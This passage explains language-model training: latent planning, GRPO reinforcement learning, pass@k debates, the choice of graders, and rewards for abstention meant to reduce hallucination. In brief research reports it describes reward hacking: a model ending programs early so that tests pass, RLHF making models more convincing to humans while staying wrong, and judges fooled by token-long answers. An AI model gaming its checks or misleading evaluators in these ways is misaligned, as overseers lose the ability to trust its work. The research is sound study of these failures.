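Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated the teacher-forcing failure in models no bigger than GPT-2 Large, and said it was unclear whether it affects ordinary text. A related weakness persists in much larger models when they have to answer without written reasoning. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked models for only the first node of a path on a star graph. A tiny transformer did better than chance on arms up to three steps long. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 reached seven when the prompt included examples.

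The models in this test had no true path to copy from, so teacher forcing cannot be the whole cause. They had to learn a chain of operations from the final answer alone, and would presumably have the same difficulty if they were trained with a reward for that answer. Some models that learned the method through fine-tuning on five-step problems could also solve eight-step ones, although direct training on six-step problems failed. Models trained to write out the backward path solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. Current assistants can usually reason in writing, so this limit matters most when they answer immediately.

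Next-token training can also produce some planning inside a model. When a model predicts a later word, it can draw on calculations it made at earlier positions, so training can favour calculations that become useful only several words later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes an example that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". It had an internal representation of "rabbit" before it wrote that line, and when the researchers altered the representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

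Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in Qwen-3 models of different sizes. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters did this consistently. Switching off the internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, which is evidence that the model was using the planned word. When completing rhyming couplets, even the larger Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but rarely shaped the rest of the line to fit it.

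Being able to read a future word from a model's internal states is not enough to show that the model is planning. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that the coming rhyme could be read from the states of Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at the line break. But altering those states showed that only Gemma-3-27B's rhyme depended on them. The other models relied throughout on the rhyme word in the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 openly available models, some with only a billion parameters, so researchers still disagree about how large a model must be to plan a rhyme.

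## Rewarding a model for being right

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets a language model learn from its own answers. Nobody needs to have written the answer before, but developers need a way to check it, and the model has to get it right sometimes.

### One group of eight answers

The aim is to raise J, the model's average reward. But a grader returns only a number, which doesn't show which tokens the model should have chosen instead. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, describe a common solution called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works in a loop:

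1. Give the model a problem and sample a group of answers, for example eight.
2. Grade each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Calculate each answer's advantage, which measures how far its grade is above or below the group's average.
4. Raise the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage, and lower it for those with a negative one.
5. Repeat with new problems and the updated model.

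The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's grades) / (standard deviation of the group's grades)

If two of the eight answers are right, the mean grade is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
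|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every grade equals the average and every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The model learns nothing from such a group, although generating it took as much computation as any other.

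As in pretraining, the push on a token is proportional to 1 minus its probability, but He and colleagues show that GRPO multiplies this push by the advantage. A token with a probability of 0.5 gets a push of +0.87 in one of the two right answers and −0.29 in a wrong one. To limit the effect of any one group, GRPO stops pushing a token once its probability has moved by more than a set proportion.

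Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a wrong answer has nine good steps and one with a sign error, training penalizes all ten. Comparing answers within the group partly corrects this. A step that appears in all eight answers gets a total of 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is 0 apart from rounding. A useful step that appears in both right answers and one wrong one gets +2.89, and a mistaken step that appears in one right answer and five wrong ones gets −1.15.

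A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, discards the wrong answers and trains the model to predict the tokens of the right ones. If a solution reaches the right answer despite a mistaken step, the model is trained to predict that step too.

### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

If a model solves a problem 25% of the time, about 90% of its groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones. At a success rate of 1%, fewer than 8% do. At a success rate of one in a million, a developer would have to generate about 125,000 groups to expect a single right answer.

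An untrained model would do far worse. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers, and perhaps only a few are right. Pretraining makes sensible answers common enough for a grader to find some to reward.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's starting point matters in chess. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, then fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was correct.

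Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. At the largest amount, ranking the models from lowest to highest loss gave almost the same order as ranking them from most to fewest puzzles solved (an absolute rank correlation of 0.99). The loss predicted results after reinforcement learning better than results before it. A language model with a billion parameters showed a similar pattern on mathematics.

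The best division of computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning depended on the total budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Reinforcement learning gave limited gains when it started from a poorly pretrained model.

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known early example of this training in language models. DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to the base model behind DeepSeek-V3 and called the result R1-Zero. It skipped supervised fine-tuning, so nobody had to write solutions for the model to imitate. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), simple rules set the reward by checking whether an answer matched the key, whether code ran correctly and whether the output had the required format.

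*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. A correct answer earned the same reward whether the writing was clear or a confusing mix of English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek therefore began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own answers, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded answers people would prefer.

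### New abilities or better odds

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. To tell these apart, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has a probability q of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

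1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

An invented test with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256.

| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

This could happen, for example, if 85% of the groups for problem B contain no right answer, so the model learns nothing from them, while training on problem A makes it stop using the approach that B needs.

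Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

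Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right on an easier test, and for five of six on AIME. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

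Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made models find solutions more efficiently, and that the original model limited what the trained one could do. In their comparison, distillation, which uses next-token prediction to train a model on solutions written by a stronger model, did extend what the model could do. A distilled model stayed ahead of its base model at every k they tested.

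Other researchers have replied that the result depends on the training. *ProRL* (2025) presents evidence that a model given longer reinforcement learning can solve problems that its base model fails even after many attempts.

The clearest counterexample comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). They trained a small transformer on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. For example, one rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a string to a single letter within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time took more tokens than that on the harder problems.

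On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to combine steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". Rejection fine-tuning helped more at first but then stalled, and it led the model to make many more invalid steps.

The researchers repeated the test with the language model Qwen3-4B on problems about simplifying logic circuits. With 16 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. The starting model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that no training problem had required.

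Both tasks needed shortcuts only because Abdulsalam and colleagues limited answer length. The results show that reinforcement learning can build new procedures from steps a model already knows, but not that it can teach the model those steps. The letter-string model did not reliably learn the shortcuts when its pretraining had included plenty of shortening steps but few of them in a row.

Shen and colleagues found both effects in chess. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. For all but the smallest models, pass@16 hardly changed.

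These disagreements matter less to someone who asks a question once, because pass@1 measures how often a single answer is right. A right answer among 256 attempts is useful only if there is a way to identify it.

### Four per cent of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the tokens responsible for the improvement in pass@1. They used GRPO to train the base model Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

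They then used both models to generate each solution. At each position, a program compared the two models' most likely tokens. If these were the same, it sampled from the base model. If they differed, it took the token from the trained model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but pass@1 rose to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain.

An earlier section exaggerated this pattern with an invented solution in which one plus or minus sign among 200 tokens decided the answer, but the principle is similar. Pretraining gives such tokens no extra weight in the loss, while a grader's verdict depends on them.

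That 4% still amounts to roughly 250 choices by the trained model per solution, since the combined solutions averaged 6,217 tokens. Those choices also affected what the base model wrote next. On its own, the base model averaged only 3,248 tokens per solution.

The first word alone accounted for 35% of the gain. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and making the base model begin with that word raised its pass@1 to 13.2%. The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 percentage points.

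Simply imitating those later choices did not work. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, often before checking its work, while the base model wrote it 0.3 times. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at places chosen by a fixed rule, its pass@1 fell to 4.5%. In the successful solutions they examined, only 2.6% of the trained model's visible replacements were words like "Wait", and about three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

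Power sampling, which makes the base model produce its most probable solutions more often, also gave no consistent gain on AIME, at least with the settings and length limit that Zhang and colleagues used, though it improved results on an easier test. Reinforcement learning had therefore done more than make the base model's most probable solutions even more probable.

The trained model lost its lead at large k, as Yue and colleagues would predict. At k = 256, it solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model solved 61.6%. The two models combined solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model but not over the base model. Combining the models can therefore keep much of the trained model's benefit without its loss of variety, although running two models for every token takes too much computation to be practical.

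### Graders, from proof checkers to model judges

Reinforcement learning raises whatever the grader measures. The graders below are in rough order of how closely a reward tracks correctness.

| Grader | What earns a reward | How a wrong answer can earn one |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step follows from the rules of logic | The formal statement is not the one people meant |
| Answer key | The final answer matches the key | The key is wrong, or faulty reasoning leads to the right answer |
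| Test program | Code gives the expected results | The code fails on cases that the tests leave out |
| Preference model | People would probably prefer the answer | People prefer a convincing mistake |
| Model judge | Another model accepts the answer | The judge makes a mistake |

Proof checkers are the strongest graders. Google DeepMind used one to train AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the company reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's contest, taking up to three days. People had first translated the problems into formal language. That step matters because a checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem.

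Answer keys work for many more problems, but they check only the final answer. Yue and colleagues found no sound reasoning in a trained model's solutions to two of the six hardest AIME problems it got right.

Programming is convenient for reinforcement learning because test programs can check a model's code. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe a test suite as "a reward function that never gets tired". But a model may find a way to pass the tests without solving the task. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model that learned during training to end a program before all of its tests had run, and so received the reward even though its code did not work.

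A preference model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score, s, and treats the difference as a prediction:

P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable. If 60% of people prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one, the best-fitting score for the wrong answer is 0.41 higher than the score for the right one. Reinforcement learning with these scores then pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

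Preference training made assistants much more useful. In a 2022 study cited in the UT Austin slides, people preferred answers from InstructGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. According to the slides, the study measured helpfulness on one set of prompts, not general ability.

Approval can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers. Preference training made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems.

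Model judges can grade almost any answer, but some accept text that contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges often rewarded a lone colon or an opening such as "Thought process:". They noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The model had learned to write only short openings like these, and the judge kept marking them correct.

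A reward that doesn't measure correctness can still improve it. In *SARL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward based only on the structure of its reasoning. A program grouped similar steps, built a network showing which groups followed one another, and rewarded tightly clustered networks with short paths between groups. The model's average score on four mathematics tests rose from 64.5 to 72.2. Training with an answer key gave 71.7, and rewarding agreement with the model's most common answer gave 71.1.

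*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that randomly assigned rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other families. These results fit the view of Yue and colleagues, because a random reward contains no information about mathematics. Some models already have the mathematical ability, and almost any reward can bring it out. A gain on a test is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything about correctness from the grader.

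### Right answers from reasoning that doesn't matter

Even an accurate answer key doesn't grade the reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how rewarding correct answers affects a model's reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and made two measurements before and after training.

To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning short at each token and made the model answer immediately. If the final answer was just as likely after a few words of reasoning as after all of it, the reasoning had little influence. To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to a second model, with and without the question. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the second model gave the same answer both times.

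Reinforcement learning improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, the reasoning had almost no effect on the answer by the end of training. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 percentage points. On the tasks where both measures ended up very low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well as training it with reasoning.

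These models were small, and they could solve many of the puzzles without written reasoning. A model may not be able to do that on harder problems. Still, the result is a reason for caution when using a model's working to decide whether to trust its answer, because the working may have played no part in producing the answer.

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, found a similar problem in chess. When they fine-tuned a language model to name the best move and then trained it with reinforcement learning, it played well, but its reasoning was inconsistent with its moves. Fine-tuning it on sequences of several moves instead led to comparable play and consistent reasoning.

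Yu and colleagues also found two remedies. One was to fine-tune the model on a small set of good reasoning examples before reinforcement learning. The other was to add rewards for causal importance and sufficiency, which improved both without reducing accuracy.

### Rewards during pretraining

If rewards help after pretraining, developers might use them during it. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong and colleagues had a model reason in writing before predicting the next token of an existing text. The model got a reward if its prediction matched the text, so any text can supply the correct answers.

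But this reward is for matching the text, so if a web page has the wrong birthday, the model is still rewarded for predicting the wrong date. A reward for exact matches is highest when the model always gives the most common answer, as greedy decoding does, whereas cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to the share of writers who give it.

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward closer to cross-entropy:

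reward = log p(next token | context, reasoning) − log p(next token | context)

The model earns a reward when its reasoning makes the actual next token more probable than it would be without that reasoning. Every token can provide some reward, even when the model's best guess is wrong.

Both methods take a lot of compute. If a model writes eight pieces of reasoning of 500 tokens each, it generates 4,000 tokens to learn from one token of text, whereas ordinary pretraining generates none. Dong and colleagues reduced the compute needed by training only on tokens that were hard to predict, and they started from a model that could already reason. Starting much earlier in training may not help, since Shen and colleagues found only limited gains from reinforcement learning on weakly pretrained models.

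### The label "next-token predictor"

Several writers argued in 2026 that models trained with rewards are no longer next-token predictors. The journalist Kelsey Piper points out in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument) that learning to predict text is only the first stage of training. When Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an old base model, it continued the sentence with invented history, whereas assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer the question.

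A reader replied below the article that later training only shifts the model's predictions, and that almost all of its information comes from the base model.

*"Next-token predictor" is the wrong mental model for LLMs* (Downes, 2026) summarises an argument by Garrin McGoldrick that compares two chess programs. One predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other picks the move with the best chance of winning, and has learned partly from games it generated itself. Both produce a next move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second program a next-move predictor.

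The argument is right about what the probabilities mean. After pretraining, a probability of 0.3 for a token is an estimate that the text continues that way 30% of the time, and anyone can check it against real text. Reinforcement learning has no existing text to predict, so a probability of 0.3 means only that the model will choose that token 30% of the time. Training changes the number according to the rewards that follow.

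Training a language model for correct answers changes it less than the contrast between the two chess programs suggests, because the model starts by imitating people. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base model and the trained model had the same first choice of next token at about 96% of positions. The reader who replied to Piper is therefore right that most of the base model remains. But the changes almost doubled the number of correct answers, so Piper is right that they matter.

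Scott Alexander raises a different objection in the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, and it applies even to base models. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about either. Alexander argues that, similarly, training a model to predict tokens does not determine what kind of calculation it uses to predict them. The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before writing the line supports this. The orbit model, which predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly without Newton's law, shows that the calculation may also be a shortcut.

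The label is still useful for anticipating some mistakes. OpenAI's o1-preview was trained with reinforcement learning but still decoded ciphers less accurately when the correct message was improbable text. A model also can't learn a stranger's date of birth from being rewarded for correct mathematics and programming. It has to rely on what it learned from predicting text, and if the grader scores both "I don't know" and a wrong date as zero, the model has no incentive to abstain.

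## Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, and what else can be rewarded

Suppose a model has a probability q of answering a question correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the expected score is q for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so guessing is better whenever q is above zero. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers can expect about 3 right answers and 997 false ones, which scores about 3 points more than saying "I don't know" every time.

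Kalai and colleagues prove that when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the question. If one answer on a finite list of plausible answers is right, at least one of them must have a probability above zero, so guessing that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. Pretraining already leads base models to make up facts that were not in their training data, and right-or-wrong scoring in later stages does not discourage this.

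### Taking points off for errors

Penalizing errors can reverse the ranking of the two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared on SimpleQA. If each right answer earns one point and each error loses one, o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong) scores −4. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would reverse the ranking, because o4-mini's 2 extra right answers came with 49 extra wrong ones.

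With a penalty of L points per error, the expected score for answering is

q − L(1 − q)

If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being correct, q, is greater than L/(1 + L). To give answering the higher expected score only above a chosen confidence t, a tester sets the penalty L at t/(1 − t). C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition programs that could decline to classify an input.

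| Confidence threshold (t) | Penalty per error (L) | Expected score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

Giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error sets the same threshold.

The rule helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. A model that estimates 80% when its real chance is 50% will answer despite a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, and will lose one point per question on average.

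### What popular tests reward

Tests affect models indirectly, because developers use test scores to choose training data, designs and methods. In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four popular leaderboards and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". For example, MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams without that option, and the programming test SWE-bench scores a faulty repair the same as an admission of uncertainty.

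The exception, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, but calibration can't replace a penalty for errors, because a model that gave only wrong answers, each with a stated confidence of 0%, would be perfectly calibrated.

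### Telling the model how errors count

People guess less on exams that penalise errors, but a model can't adjust like this unless the prompt mentions the scoring. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule with each question.

In February 2026 they tried this with four models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They also tested a check against false answers, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. Each cell below gives the score without the check, then the score with it.

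| Model | Accuracy (%), no rule stated | Accuracy (%), told to always guess | Right minus wrong (points), 50% threshold stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

When no rule was stated, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of all questions, but it lowered the accuracy of all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the rule was stated, the check improved every score.

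The middle column is weaker evidence than it looks because its prompt told models never to abstain, so the researchers changed the check to have the model pick the better of its two answers. The check also improved all four scores when the researchers deducted a point per error without telling the models, so a penalty is enough to make the check worthwhile. Telling a model the rule lets it adjust how much it guesses, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%.

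The models adjusted too little when the penalty for errors was high. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Stating the rule also reversed the ranking of two smaller models. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of questions and was right on 16.0%, while o4-mini was right on 20.6%. When the prompt told both to guess, GPT-5-mini was right on 21.8% and o4-mini on 20.2%. Only about one in eleven of GPT-5-mini's extra answers was right, so most of its earlier abstentions were sensible.

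Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts. Even a model that always follows a stated threshold needs a sensible default for when the prompt doesn't include one.

### The hallucination tax

In reinforcement learning, the scores change the model directly. With a right-or-wrong reward, a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions doesn't change the model, because every reward is the same. If the group has at least one right answer, training makes both wrong answers and abstentions less likely. The reward therefore never encourages abstention.

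In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect on four openly available models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on 246 unsolvable problems. One problem gave the average of a list of consecutive whole numbers after one number was erased, but omitted the list's first number. A trained model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

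After training, none of the models declined to answer more than 2% of these problems. Across the tests, training reduced some refusal rates by more than 80%.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones and rewarded the models for answering "I don't know" to them. Three of the models declined 73–90% of the unsolvable test problems, but the smallest model declined only 1%. The training also made models more likely to decline factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. On solvable problems, accuracy mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, but on one set of 40 contest problems it fell by 3 to 10 points.

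This remedy trains a model to detect when a question has no answer, but not when the model itself lacks the answer, because "I don't know" still earned 0 on solvable problems, the same as a wrong answer. The scoring therefore still favors guessing a stranger's birthday, since that question has an answer.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

A more direct remedy is to give abstentions their own reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group of one abstention and one wrong answer, a right-or-wrong reward treats the two equally, but this reward gives the abstention an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer an advantage of −1.

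They trained two models with each kind of reward and tested them on four sets of factual questions. The table gives average percentages when the models had no documents to consult.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Three-outcome reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
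| Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Three-outcome reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Rewarding only right answers led Llama to give 4.6 more right answers per 100 questions, but also 10.2 more wrong ones. The three-outcome reward removed most of the wrong answers, but it also reduced right answers by 1.1 per 100 questions for Llama and 4.1 for Qwen.

When the models could read retrieved documents, right-or-wrong training reduced Llama's wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7%, probably because the documents often contained the answer. The three-outcome reward reduced its wrong answers to 18.8%.

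Right-or-wrong training does the most harm to a model that often abstained before it. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two models, Qwen and Llama, on questions that people had typed into a search engine. Qwen had abstained on 32.5% of the questions. After right-or-wrong training it stopped abstaining, and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. Llama had abstained on only 6.0%, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7%.

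The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried several values of r on four-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

| Reward for abstaining (r) | Confidence threshold | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen3 4B abstained |
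|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

A random guess among four choices is right 25% of the time, so when the reward for abstaining (r) is −0.5, abstaining scores no better on average than guessing, and neither model abstained. Raising r from −0.25 to 0 reduced Granite's wrong answers from 46% to 6%, but also reduced its right answers from 46% to 15%. These percentages come from only about 100 test questions.

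On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the model did not learn to abstain.

### How training can end in constant abstention

Granite's 100% abstention rate is an extreme case of a common problem. Gao and colleagues attribute the problem to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups are frequent early in training.

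If six of eight responses are wrong and earn −1, and the other two are abstentions and earn 0, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73. A right answer gets the same advantage in a group with two right answers and six wrong ones. A model that knows few of the answers produces many more groups that mix wrong answers with abstentions than groups that mix wrong answers with right ones, so it learns to abstain before it learns to answer correctly.

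Making abstention less rewarding does not weaken this push. If an abstention earned −0.9 instead of 0, it would earn only slightly more than a wrong answer, but dividing by the standard deviation would raise its advantage back to +1.73. In one of Gao and colleagues' runs, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, so training could not undo the change.

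Their method, KARL, makes the reward depend on the group. If at least one answer is right, right answers earn 1 while wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers −1. During the first stage of training, half of the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward instead, which gives the model time to improve its answers before it learns to abstain. These are the results for Llama on the search-engine questions:

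| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Three-outcome reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Per 100 questions, KARL gave 7.8 more right answers than the three-outcome reward, but also 5.2 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, KARL is therefore better only if a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 60%. KARL's rule encourages the model to answer even at low confidence. If a model is right 10% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 57% chance of containing a right one, and when it does, training penalises abstaining.

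In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found another way that a model can come to abstain constantly, which does not depend on dividing by the standard deviation. Developers often add a penalty to the training objective for moving the model away from its starting point. One might expect this penalty to stop a model from abandoning questions it used to answer.

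The term fails because its effect weakens along with the reward's. If a model answers a question with probability p, both effects on its decision to answer contain the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001, so a model that rarely answers gets almost no push to answer more often.

Che and colleagues prove that a model can drift into this state if answering every question would lose points on average and its decisions about different questions share parameters. Learning to abstain on hard questions then makes it abstain on easy ones too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

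They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions that it could usually answer correctly. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering one fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a comparison run, they removed the rewards for a separate set of hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

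Their analysis also shows that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If seven of eight answers are abstentions and one is an attempt, the attempt has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. A penalty of 9 should make the model answer only above 90% confidence, but when attempts are this rare, GRPO trains it to answer above 50%. This does not affect Wei and colleagues' reward, because their penalty was already 1.

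### Rewarding an honest confidence

A model does not have to choose between a plain answer and silence. It can always answer and say how likely the answer is to be right, much as AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to its predictions. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

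R = y − (c − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, originally a measure of the accuracy of weather forecasts.

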